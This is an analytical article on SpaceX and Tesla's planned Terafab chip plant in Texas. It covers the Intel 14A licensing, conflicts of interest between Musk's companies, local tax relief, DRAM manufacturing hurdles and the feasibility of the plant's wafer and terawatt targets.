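Tesla's share is much less clear. In May SpaceX told investors in its share prospectus that it had agreed with Tesla on "a general framework" for developing Terafab. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) reported that the two companies had not settled the financial terms, the ownership of intellectual property or how long they would work together. Tesla and Intel, the other partner, were both free to leave the project.

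Electrek concluded that Musk had rushed the announcement to help sell SpaceX's shares. The timing fits, since he announced the joint project in March and SpaceX filed its prospectus in May. However, companies must warn investors about what could go wrong, and a two-month-old project would normally have few signed contracts. The later permits, staff and equipment orders make it unlikely that Terafab was meant only to attract investors, though they don't show that the plan for the full $119 billion plant is serious.

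Sina Finance reported on 2 December that SpaceX and Tesla employees work as one team, side by side in an Austin office building. The team had grown from a few dozen people to about 300 in several months, with many recruits from Intel and from TSMC's American operations. John Federspiel, a senior SpaceX engineer, leads the project overall. Gary Jiang, who spent 17 years in manufacturing at Intel and joined Tesla in June, runs Terafab within Tesla.

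### Intel and its 14A process

Besides a building, a chipmaker needs a process, the long sequence of steps, machine settings and materials that turns a blank wafer into working chips. Each new generation takes years and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC and Samsung don't share theirs, but Intel, which has struggled to find outside customers for its factories, is willing to license its own.

Intel announced in April that it had joined Terafab as a "strategic partner". Musk plans to use Intel's 14A process, which is one generation after 18A, the company's most advanced process in production. The "A" stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, but the number is a label for the generation and doesn't measure any part of the chip.

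In the spring it was unclear whether Intel or the Terafab team would run the manufacturing steps inside the plant, according to The Standard's *SpaceX targets in house GPUs as it warns investors*. By December the Terafab team had begun to receive Intel's 14A documents and was putting parts of the process into practice, Sina Finance reported. Intel engineers were helping it choose equipment. This suggests that the team intends to run the process itself with Intel's help.

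Licensing 14A would save Terafab years of research, but it wouldn't guarantee a good yield. Two fabs can follow the same recipe and get very different results, because much of the skill lies in finding out why particular wafers fail. That explains why the team has hired so many people from Intel. Jiang's experience is especially relevant, since he managed installing the machines for 18A and increasing its output.

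As a large licensee, Terafab would bring Intel money and help persuade other customers that 14A works, but it is also hiring Intel's engineers and might later compete with Intel's factories. Tesla has recently discussed having Intel make its AI chips in Intel's own plants, which would be a simpler way for Intel to benefit. If they agree, Tesla would get some of the chips Musk wants without waiting for Terafab, and would need Terafab less.

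### Two companies with different shareholders

Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX but owns a different share of each. He has about 20% of the votes at Tesla and 84% at SpaceX, according to TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026). The price Terafab charges Tesla for chips will therefore move money between two groups of investors, and Musk may gain more from one price than from another.

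If SpaceX charged Tesla $1 billion more than a fair price, and Musk owned 20% of Tesla and 40% of SpaceX, he would lose $200 million through Tesla and gain $400 million through SpaceX. Tesla's other shareholders would get almost none of the money back, since Tesla owns less than 1% of SpaceX. The 40% is invented for this example. Musk has 84% of SpaceX's votes, but he owns a smaller share of the company because his shares carry extra votes.

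Besides the price of chips, there is the question of whether SpaceX should pay Tesla for its manufacturing knowledge. Tesla's shareholders could reasonably expect this if Tesla pays for the research fab in Austin and its engineers learn there how to make chips that SpaceX then produces in Grimes County. SpaceX's shareholders worry that their company would own a very expensive plant designed partly for Tesla, which has no obligation to buy the plant's chips.

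Few formal rules limit Musk at SpaceX. The company told investors in its *S-1/A* that it intends to use exemptions from some of Nasdaq's governance rules, which it qualifies for because Musk controls most of the votes. It has also given up any claim to certain business opportunities that come to Musk, so he can take them to Tesla or elsewhere.

It is also unclear who ultimately owns land that may supply the plant's water. On 27 May, a week before the county voted on the project, a Wyoming company bought about 2,800 acres that include a pump station on the Navasota River. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, signed the company's papers, but the land deeds name the top lawyer at xAI, which is part of SpaceX. If the land belongs to Musk personally, SpaceX may pay its own chief executive for water. In July, Cape Fear Advisors could not establish whether Musk or SpaceX owned the land.

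### The end of the merger talks

A merger would have given Tesla's and SpaceX's shareholders a stake in the same company, so they would no longer have had opposing interests in the price of chips. Musk said in July that there was "more and more overlap, especially with Terafab". In October he confirmed that the companies were in talks and argued that combining them would deepen their cooperation on chip design, robotics and software, according to *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026). *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Tesla had signed $30 billion of credit agreements on 29 September that allowed a merger with a company Musk controls if certain credit ratings were in place.

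On 7 December Tesla and SpaceX announced that they had ended their merger talks because they could not agree on terms, including what each company was worth. The week before, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, had reported "good progress". SpaceX said it would continue with its "stand-alone strategy", according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026).

Musk wanted the merger but could not take part in the negotiations because of his position at both companies, so five directors negotiated instead. At their stock market values of $1.62 trillion for Tesla and $1.79 trillion for SpaceX, Tesla's shareholders would have owned 47.5% of the combined company. Valuing Tesla 10% higher would have entitled them to 49.9%, a difference worth about $80 billion, or nearly five times the cost of Terafab's first phase.

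The failed merger doesn't stop Terafab, but the companies still need the contracts that merging would have made unnecessary. The failure is also somewhat reassuring for Tesla's shareholders, because it shows that directors were willing to refuse a deal Musk wanted. But both committees have dissolved, so someone else will have to negotiate Terafab's terms independently of him.

### A terawatt of computing a year

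SpaceX says Terafab's goal is to make a terawatt of computing hardware each year, meaning enough chips to use a trillion watts of power if all of them ran at once. At a kilowatt per chip, that would be a billion chips a year.

Terafab's planned output of one terawatt of chips a year is ten times the 100 gigawatts a year that Musk had mentioned to Patel. A terawatt is about twice the average electricity use of the United States, and Terafab would add that much every year while the older chips were still running. SpaceX's target for the end of 2027 is 13 gigawatts of computing, according to the newsletter's October issue, *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). One year of Terafab's planned output would be 77 times as much.

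The plant would make one kind of chip for Tesla's cars and Optimus robots and another for SpaceX's data centres in orbit. A million robots and 2 million cars would need 6 million chips. At a kilowatt each, those chips would use 6 gigawatts, or 0.6% of Terafab's one-terawatt goal. Almost all the remaining chips would have to go into space, so Tesla could have all the chips it needs even if Terafab missed the goal by 99%.

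Watts are also an odd measure of a chip factory's output, because they count the electricity its chips use, not the work they do. If engineers halved a one-kilowatt chip's power use without slowing it down, a billion of them would count as half a terawatt of computing instead of one, although customers would be better off. Data-centre companies use watts because electricity often limits them. For a fab, wafer output and yield are more informative.

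SpaceX doesn't expect Terafab to meet all its needs. It told investors that it would continue to buy "a significant portion" of its computing hardware from other companies, Tom's Hardware reported.

### Volume production in 2028

In May SpaceX told investors that it and Tesla had not yet set a timetable. On its results call of 20 October, Musk said he expected Terafab to make chips in volume in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, a schedule he called "very aggressive", according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

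If Terafab met that date, it would be ready before the shortage that Musk had predicted in January for 2029 or 2030. But the date is hard to reconcile with the schedule that SpaceX filed with Texas a few months earlier, which shows the following taxable property at the site:

| Year | Taxable property in Grimes County |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 million |
| 2027 | $176 million |
| 2028 | $4.2 billion |
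| 2029 | $10.7 billion |

To make chips in volume by the autumn of 2028, a fab needs a finished building and most of its machines by early that year. Taxable value can lag behind construction, so the schedule doesn't rule out Musk's date, but $176 million of property in 2027 would be very little for a plant due to open in 2028. Either SpaceX has sped up its plans since the spring, or Musk gave a more optimistic date than his company gave the state.

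The usual pace of construction also suggests a later date. Graves reported in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (3 December 2026) that SpaceX filed permits as its construction period in Grimes County opened. Musk is allowing two years at most, while TSMC's chief executive said that building a fab and bringing it to full production takes three to five years. Counted from December 2026, that would put full production between late 2029 and late 2031.

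Foundations were visible in September, most likely for the research fab in Austin, since SpaceX was still filing permits in Grimes County in December. If the Austin fab is making a few thousand wafers a month by 2028, Musk could fairly say that Terafab is producing chips, and Tesla could put them in its cars. But 1.8 million chips a year would draw less than 0.2% of a terawatt. The test of the larger plan is whether the Grimes County plant is producing chips in 2028.

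### Tax relief and local objections

On 3 June Grimes County's commissioners voted 4 to 1 to exempt the plant from ordinary property tax. SpaceX will pay $10 million upfront and then $20 million a year for 35 years, or about $700 million in total, according to KEDT's *Grimes County leaders approve tax break for planned SpaceX chip facility* (2026) and Tom's Hardware. From 2037 SpaceX will formally pay the full tax, but the county will return everything above $20 million.

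This is a lot of money for a county of 34,000 people, nearly $600 a year for each of them, but it is much less than the ordinary tax on a completed plant. At an assumed tax rate of 0.4%, the roughly $45 billion of property that SpaceX expects to have there in 2036 would bring in $180 million a year. The county does better from the agreement in the early years, since the same rate on $176 million of property in 2027 would raise only $0.7 million. At that rate, the agreement becomes worse for the county than ordinary taxation once the property is worth more than $5 billion, which SpaceX expects in 2029.

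Grimes County Judge Joe Fauth, who heads the commissioners, defended the deal by saying the $20 million a year was "guaranteed to us", according to ABC13's *Grimes County grants tax break to SpaceX for proposed facility*. That overstates the county's position, because SpaceX can cancel the contract. The deal is easier to defend if SpaceX would have built elsewhere without the tax relief, because refusing it would have left the county with nothing.

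The state accepted that argument when it approved separate relief from school taxes, worth about $1.66 billion through 2046. The Texas Comptroller, who reviews such applications, found that the relief was a compelling factor in SpaceX's choice of site. SpaceX had named Arizona as a competitor that would offer a better return after tax. Cape Fear Advisors objects that Musk's companies plan a fab in Arizona anyway. That plan doesn't prove that the Texas fab would have come without help, but companies applying for tax relief have an incentive to name a rival site, and outsiders can seldom check whether they would have gone there. Grimes County had no independent study of the costs and benefits. Texas also gave SpaceX a $30 million grant, or $10,000 for each of the 3,000 expected jobs.

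More than 100 residents came to the June hearing. One of them, Sadie May, opposed a tax break "for the world's richest man", according to Quartz (2026), and others feared for the county's rural character. Federspiel promised that the plant would take its water from a reservoir rather than the county's groundwater and would have its own fire and medical teams. David Tullos, the commissioner who voted against the deal, wanted more discussion first. Another resident said most people would reject the plan in a vote, but the county held no referendum.

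The county also set the condition that SpaceX may not support a proposed high-speed railway between Dallas and Houston, which would have a station about ten miles from the plant, Texas Rail Advocates (2026) reported. Fauth called the condition non-negotiable.

Secrecy added to the distrust. On 25 June the county asked the Texas attorney general for permission to withhold its correspondence with SpaceX, Tesla and Intel from KBTX, a local television station. In August, SpaceX's representatives answered questions from commissioners and residents, and officials confirmed that the school-tax agreements were in force (Graves, 2026, *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court*).

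The Texas election in November therefore came too late to decide whether the plant would get its tax relief. Newly elected officials inherit contracts their predecessors signed, though they still have some influence over roads and public services. Graves (2026) reported in *SpaceX TeraFab project brings growth to Navasota and Grimes County* that roads, public services and housing were the main local worries by December. Navasota, the county's largest town, will need to prepare for thousands of construction workers well before the plant starts making chips.

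## Whether Terafab can make memory chips

Intel's 14A process gives Terafab a way to make logic chips, but neither Tesla nor SpaceX has announced where Terafab's DRAM process will come from. This gap is serious because Terafab reportedly told toolmakers in the autumn of 2026 that it wants to use about 70% of its wafers for memory. With enough money and time, anyone can buy buildings and machines, but a modern DRAM process is harder to get because the few companies that have one are making record profits from it.

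### How makers build a DRAM chip

To store a one in a DRAM cell, the chip switches on the cell's transistor and lets charge flow into its capacitor. To read the cell, it switches the transistor on again, and an amplifier detects the tiny change in voltage as the charge flows out. Reading empties the capacitor, so the amplifier has to write the value back.

The capacitor is the hardest part to shrink. The charge it can hold at a given voltage is proportional to its capacitance, C = εA/d, where A is the area of the facing plates, d is the distance between them and ε depends on the insulating material. A flat capacitor small enough for a modern cell would hold too little charge to read. Makers therefore etch deep, narrow holes and line them with a conductor, an insulator a few nanometres thick and a second conductor. The plate area is then roughly that of a cylinder's wall, π × diameter × height.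 A maker that halves the diameter has to double the height to keep the same capacitance, and very tall, thin structures tend to bend or come out uneven.

This difficulty has slowed the whole industry. SemiAnalysis found that DRAM density, which used to double every 18 months, doubled only once in the decade to 2024. DIGITIMES's *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead* (2026) describes a dispute between makers over a smaller memory cell, which takes up four squares, each as wide as the chip's smallest feature, instead of six. This could fit 50% more bits into the same area. CXMT is preparing to produce the cell commercially, while Micron argues that the limits of the capacitor cancel out much of the cost advantage.

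A fab builds the chip in layers. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, etches away the exposed parts, fills the gaps with new material and polishes the surface flat. It repeats this cycle many times over several months to make the transistors, the lines that connect them, the capacitors and the wiring on top.

A logic fab uses the same basic cycle and many of the same machines as a memory fab, but a process like 14A has no steps for building billions of deep capacitors. Its transistors are designed to switch very fast and can leak some current, whereas a DRAM transistor has to keep the charge in its capacitor from leaking away for tens of milliseconds. Adding capacitors to a logic process is difficult because each new step can heat or contaminate the parts already on the wafer.

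Memory is easier to make than logic in some ways. DRAM has fewer layers of wiring, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* notes that a DRAM fab needs fewer tools. DRAM's regular pattern also makes defects easier to repair. A 16-gigabit chip has about 17 billion cells, so if one in a billion is faulty, the chip has about 17 bad cells. Makers include spare rows and columns, test every chip on the wafer, and permanently replace faulty rows and columns with the spares. They test the chips again after packaging, at high and low temperatures, to find cells that lose their charge too quickly.

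HBM adds more problems. To make the vertical connections, the maker etches holes through each die and fills them with metal, then grinds the wafer thinner than a hair before stacking the dies. SemiAnalysis reported that SK Hynix, in its plans for HBM4, compared three ways to join the dies: pressing and heating each one in turn, melting the solder of a whole stack at once, and bonding copper directly to copper without solder. A logic fab could make the base die, which contains mostly ordinary circuits, but the memory dies above it still need a DRAM process.

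### Where the process could come from

Musk told investors in April that the research fab in Austin would make memory, logic, and the masks that carry the chip patterns. In *Tesla Q126 Earnings Call Transcript*, Keating (2026) interrupts Musk's answer to ask "Where's the memory process going to come from?" Musk had named only Intel's 14A process. In July he said that Tesla would "have to solve memory, logic, and packaging" to produce Optimus in large numbers, according to AllMind's transcript, but he again did not say where the memory technology would come from.

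Licensing an existing maker's technology would be the quickest way for Terafab to make memory chips. In *Should Intel enter the memory business again?*, the blogger alexintel claimed in May that Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix had all refused to license theirs to Terafab. The post gives no evidence, but a refusal would make sense, because a maker that earns very high margins has little reason to help a new competitor, particularly one that hopes to match Samsung's output.

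However, PSMC, a small Taiwanese maker, recently licensed an older process from Micron, according to the same post. That process is from the second generation of 10-nanometre-class DRAM, while the newest HBM uses the sixth. An older process is less of a handicap than it used to be, because density now grows more slowly. When density doubled every 18 months, a maker three years behind got 75% fewer bits from each wafer. At the pace of the past decade, it would get about 19% fewer. Terafab could make useful memory with a process that Micron no longer considers valuable, if Micron or another company would license one to it.

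Intel is the obvious partner, since it already works with Terafab, but it stopped making DRAM in 1985. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Hints at Memory Reentry* (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, hinted in August at a return to memory and mentioned hiring Seok-Hee Lee, a former head of SK Hynix. Later that month, Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, ruled out making DRAM again, according to HostZealot's *Intel Chooses Smarter Memory Integration Instead of Making Memory Chips Again* (2026). HostZealot is a web-hosting company and not the best source on Intel's strategy, but it names the conference where Zinsner spoke. The two statements are compatible if Intel wants to design and stack memory that other companies make.

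Terafab can also develop its own process, and the best evidence of its plans suggests that it intends to. TrendForce's *Tesla’s Terafab Takes Shape in Texas with $16.8B First Phase* (2026) reported that Tesla has advertised for an engineer to work on DRAM below 20 nanometres, including the design of the memory cell. The job also covers 3D DRAM, which stacks cells within one chip, and two experimental kinds of memory that store data as magnetism or electrical resistance. This range suggests that Tesla hadn't yet chosen a technology. The advertisement doesn't rule out a licence, though, because a company with a finished process to copy would still need such an engineer.

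Patents would still be a problem for a process developed from scratch, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have spent decades patenting ways to build DRAM cells. CXMT avoided this problem by acquiring technology from Qimonda, a German maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Alexintel suggests that Intel could buy PSMC or license old patents, then share a DRAM process with Tesla. There is no sign that either company has agreed to this.

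### From an empty site to working memory

Terafab has to put up a building, install the machines, develop a process, raise the yield and get its customers to approve the chips. A company can develop a process in a research fab while builders work on the production plant, which is presumably why Tesla started in Austin.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* reports that Tesla broke ground on the research fab in April 2026. SemiAnalysis expects construction to take 15 months and installing the equipment another six, so Tesla could start experimenting with wafers around the beginning of 2028. Building the cleanroom, where the machines stand, takes much of that time because it needs filtered air, very stable floors, and pipes for gases and purified water.

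Developing the manufacturing process will probably take longer than constructing the building. Tom's Hardware estimates that a new leading-edge process takes five years or more to go from early research to mass production. That estimate is for logic chips, and copying an older DRAM process should take less time. But five years is how long experienced chipmakers need.

Terafab would also have to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. Tan described an improvement of 7 to 8% a month as the industry's best practice, Converge Digest reported. If that means 7.5 percentage points, a fab that starts at 20% reaches 70% in about seven months. If it means 7.5% more working chips than the month before, the same improvement takes about 17 months. An inexperienced team should expect to take longer in either case.

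Customer approval may be easier for Terafab than for an independent newcomer because its customers are its owners, so it doesn't have to persuade companies like Nvidia or Dell to try an unknown brand of memory. But its chips would still take time to test. Tesla needs chips that work for years in a car through heat and cold, and SpaceX needs memory that can survive radiation in orbit, where it can't be replaced.

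Existing memory makers are quicker at all of this, but their projects still take years. SK Hynix began ordering equipment for the first phase of its Yongin fab in July 2026, with plans for 20,000 wafers a month, and hopes to start production in 2027 (DIGITIMES, 2026). DIGITIMES also describes Samsung and SK Hynix as racing to get a new memory hub in Gwangju running within four years. *SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs* (Lilly, 2026) reports that SK Hynix has committed $38.1 billion to new fabs at Yongin and Cheongju. That is more than twice the announced cost of Terafab's entire first phase, which is supposed to cover logic and packaging as well as memory.

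Musk's date of late 2028 for volume production looks too early even for logic chips. Converge Digest reported that Intel plans to begin trial production on its 14A process in 2028 and volume production in 2029. To meet Musk's date, Terafab would have to produce chips in volume on Intel's process before Intel does. Memory has no comparable date, and because Terafab has no memory process to install, its memory production will very likely start later than its logic production.

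### Two newer chipmakers

Rapidus, a company the Japanese government set up with industry in 2022, is the closest comparison for a new maker of advanced chips. It licensed its transistor design from IBM, built a fab in Hokkaido, and has made a prototype 2-nanometre chip. By July 2026 it had an advanced lithography machine running but no customer committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). It aims to start production in 2027, five years after its founding.

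Terafab has some advantages over Rapidus. Intel is sharing a whole manufacturing process with Terafab, whereas IBM's licence left Rapidus to develop most of the steps itself. Terafab also has Tesla and SpaceX, which want its chips. But five years from Terafab's start in early 2026 would be early 2031, and Rapidus has not yet shown that five years is enough. Rapidus also makes only logic chips, not memory.

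CXMT is a better comparison for memory. It was founded in 2016, started from Qimonda's technology, and had strong support from the Chinese state. After ten years, it earned 9% of the world's DRAM revenue. That is impressive for a newcomer, and it shows that the three big makers can't keep everyone out. Terafab is meant to grow several times larger than CXMT in less time, with no known memory technology to start from.

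### A million wafers a month

In November 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Terafab had informally told equipment makers it wanted to produce a million wafers a month, about 700,000 for memory and over 300,000 for logic. 金融界's *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (2026) gives the fullest account of the report and notes that the total is about 40 times the 25,000 wafers planned at Rapidus.

Other outlets disagree about the date. 钛媒体's *马斯克Terafab目标曝光* and a Serbian article, *Terafab cilja 700.000 vafela mesečno za memoriju do 2032* (2026), say Terafab aims to reach the target by 2032, while 金融界 and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* say after 2032. The Serbian article also credits Nikkei, so the two versions are probably different readings of the same report. "After 2032" is more likely to be right because it appears in the more detailed account,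 but it is a much weaker commitment because it sets no deadline.

If Terafab started making memory in late 2028 and had to reach 700,000 wafers a month by the end of 2032, it would have to add 175,000 wafers of monthly capacity every year, nearly nine times the capacity of Yongin's first phase.

钛媒体 puts Samsung's current DRAM capacity at 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month. The other figures in this table are rough estimates based on each company's share of DRAM revenue, assuming each company earns about as much per wafer as Samsung.

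| | DRAM wafers a month |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 650,000 to 700,000 |
| SK Hynix | about 510,000 |
| Micron | about 370,000 |
| All makers | about 1.8 million |
| Terafab's target for memory | about 700,000 |

The target is therefore about 39% of today's world capacity. It may include some NAND flash, since the reports mention only "memory". The logic target of 300,000 wafers a month is also ambitious. It would be 21% of the 1.4 million a month that the industry association SEMI (2025) forecast as world capacity for advanced logic and similar processes in 2028.

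The target of a million wafers a month also doesn't fit the budget. Tom's Hardware assumes that a DRAM fab costs at least $20 billion and processes about 150,000 wafers a month, while an advanced logic fab costs about $30 billion and processes 20,000. On those assumptions, fabs for 700,000 memory wafers a month would cost about $93 billion, and fabs for 300,000 logic wafers would cost $450 billion. The total of about $540 billion is more than four times the highest estimate for the whole Grimes County campus. Either Terafab would need several such campuses, or the target is an aspiration for the 2030s with no cost estimate.

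### How much memory a terawatt needs

SpaceX has a far larger goal of a terawatt of computing a year, or a billion one-kilowatt processors. If each had 192 gigabytes of HBM, they would need 192 exabytes (192 billion gigabytes) of memory, nearly four times the 51 exabytes of DRAM the whole industry now makes in a year.

Converting this into wafers requires an estimate of how much HBM a wafer holds. Makers don't publish the figure, but two rough methods give similar answers. The first starts from total output. Dividing 51 exabytes by the 21 million or so DRAM wafers processed in a year gives an average of about 2,400 gigabytes per wafer. If HBM takes 23% of the wafers and each yields a third as many bits as a conventional wafer, a conventional wafer holds about 2,800 gigabytes and an HBM wafer about 940. The second method starts from die size. A wafer has room for roughly 520 HBM dies of 3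 gigabytes and about 120 square millimetres each. If two thirds of them end up in working stacks, the wafer provides about 1,040 gigabytes. The calculations below use 1,000 gigabytes per wafer.

At that density, 700,000 wafers a month would provide 8.4 exabytes of HBM a year. This is about 16% of current world DRAM output, but enough for only 44 million processors, or 4% of a terawatt. The next table varies the assumptions.

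| Power and HBM per processor | HBM per wafer | Memory per year | Wafers a month | Multiple of Terafab's memory target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW, 192 GB | 1,000 GB | 192 exabytes | 16 million | 23 |
| 1 kW, 288 GB | 1,000 GB | 288 exabytes | 24 million | 34 |
| 2 kW, 192 GB | 1,000 GB | 96 exabytes | 8 million | 11 |
| 1 kW, 192 GB | 2,000 GB | 192 exabytes | 8 million | 11 |
| 2 kW, 192 GB | 2,000 GB | 96 exabytes | 4 million | 6 |

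Even in the last row, Terafab's memory target is less than a fifth of what a terawatt requires. In the first row, the memory alone would take more than the 11.1 million wafers a month that SEMI forecast for 2028 across all chip types and all fabs using the standard 300-millimetre wafer.

Tom's Hardware discusses a much lower estimate by the research firm Bernstein, which calculated that a terawatt would need 15.8 million HBM wafers a year, or about 1.3 million a month. But to hold 192 exabytes, each of those wafers would have to contain about 12 terabytes, twelve times the 1,000 gigabytes estimated above. Bernstein may have counted each stack of 12 or more dies as a single chip. Tom's Hardware used Bernstein's number to conclude that Terafab would need nine to twelve DRAM fabs. With 1,000 gigabytes per wafer it would need more than 100, so the article, though very sceptical, probably understates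 how hard it would be to make the memory.

The reported split between memory and logic is also poorly suited to HBM. With 50 processors on each logic wafer, 300,000 wafers a month would produce 180 million processors a year. For each processor, the memory fabs could make only 47 gigabytes of HBM, or about 130 gigabytes of conventional DRAM. Terafab may therefore be planning chips with cheaper, slower memory, or it may expect to keep buying HBM from others. The 70% may also be only a round number that someone mentioned to a supplier.

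Tesla itself needs very little memory by comparison. The amount of memory in its future chips is uncertain, so this table covers several possible amounts for the 6 million chips in a million robots and 2 million cars.

| Memory in each Tesla chip | Wafers a month | Share of Terafab's memory target |
|---|---|---|
| 64 GB of conventional DRAM | 11,000 | 1.6% |
| 192 GB of conventional DRAM | 34,000 | 5% |
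| 192 GB of HBM | 96,000 | 14% |

### Machines and suppliers

Terafab has approached toolmakers since the spring. Teams from SpaceX and Tesla asked Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research for prices and delivery times, and also contacted Samsung, according to The Next Web's *Musk is asking chip suppliers to move at ‘light speed’* (2026). In early November, several Terafab purchasing managers visited Japan to discuss delivery dates and mass-production plans, 金融界 reported. Tom's Hardware said they had asked some toolmakers to deliver within months.

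The most important machine comes from ASML, the only maker of lithography systems that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns. Tom's Hardware, citing the journalist Tim Culpan, reported that Terafab would receive its first EUV machine in mid-2027. If SemiAnalysis is right about the building, the machine will sit idle for some months. Accepting it early may still make sense, because a customer that gives up its place in ASML's queue could wait much longer for another machine.

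ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025. If a memory wafer needs five passes through an EUV machine, and each machine handles 100,000 passes a month, Terafab's 700,000 memory wafers a month would need 35 machines. ASML could supply those over several years while still supplying its other customers. The logic fabs would be harder to equip. Tom's Hardware assumes that each one needs 100 lithography machines of all kinds, so 15 fabs would need 1,500, more than eight years of ASML's output of advanced machines at the 2025 rate. TrendForce reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has spoken with Musk and expects projects like Terafab to put growing pressure on toolmakers' capacity.

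South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor has reportedly won an order for advanced packaging equipment, the first known order of its kind for a Korean company at Terafab (Li, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab*). Hanmi is best known for machines that bond HBM dies into stacks. The order suggests that the packaging plans are real, but it is weak evidence that Terafab will make its own DRAM, because Terafab could use the same equipment to package memory from Micron.

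The million-wafer figure is even weaker evidence. A new customer benefits from presenting large plans, since toolmakers give priority to customers that may buy thousands of machines. The supplier takes the risk, because it has to hire staff and expand its factory before the orders arrive. Japanese and Korean suppliers seem aware of this. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* that they and outside analysts question whether the schedule or the demand will hold.

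### The best case

The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026) quotes SpaceX's warning to investors that there was "no assurance" of meeting its Terafab goals. Such warnings are routine, so this one is weak evidence of the odds. Tom's Hardware gives a more useful judgement, calling the full terawatt "quite unrealistic" but seeing some sense in a smaller Terafab that makes part of what Musk's companies need.

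A partner would improve Terafab's odds of making memory more than anything else. TechInsights considers both a partnership with Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron and in-house development. A partner could run a DRAM line on Terafab's site while Tesla and SpaceX paid for the building and promised to buy the output. Micron already has a good relationship with Tesla. Musk said in July that Micron had reserved significant capacity for Tesla in the coming years, on reasonable terms. This arrangement is sensible for Tesla, which needs memory long before Terafab can make any, although The Next Web's *Musk thanks Micron for chips, and builds a $55bn fab* describes it as odd that Musk would thank a supplier he was planning to replace. The arrangement also gives Micron some reason to prefer a joint project to a new rival.

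Without a partner, Terafab would do best to start with conventional DRAM on an older process and leave HBM for later. Intel may offer a way to increase the bandwidth of such chips. Alexintel describes an Intel stacking method called ZAM that reached roughly the bandwidth of future HBM with 20-nanometre DRAM, though the stack held much less data and nobody has shown that it can be manufactured in volume.

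If this worked, even the Austin fab could make enough memory to matter to Tesla. If it devoted 1,500 wafers a month to memory and got half as many good bits from each as an established maker does, it would produce about 25 million gigabytes a year, enough for nearly 200,000 cars or robots with 128 gigabytes each. Tesla could plausibly reach that output in the early 2030s if it hires enough experienced DRAM engineers and settles the patent issues. The chips would probably cost more than Micron's, except during a shortage like the one in 2026.
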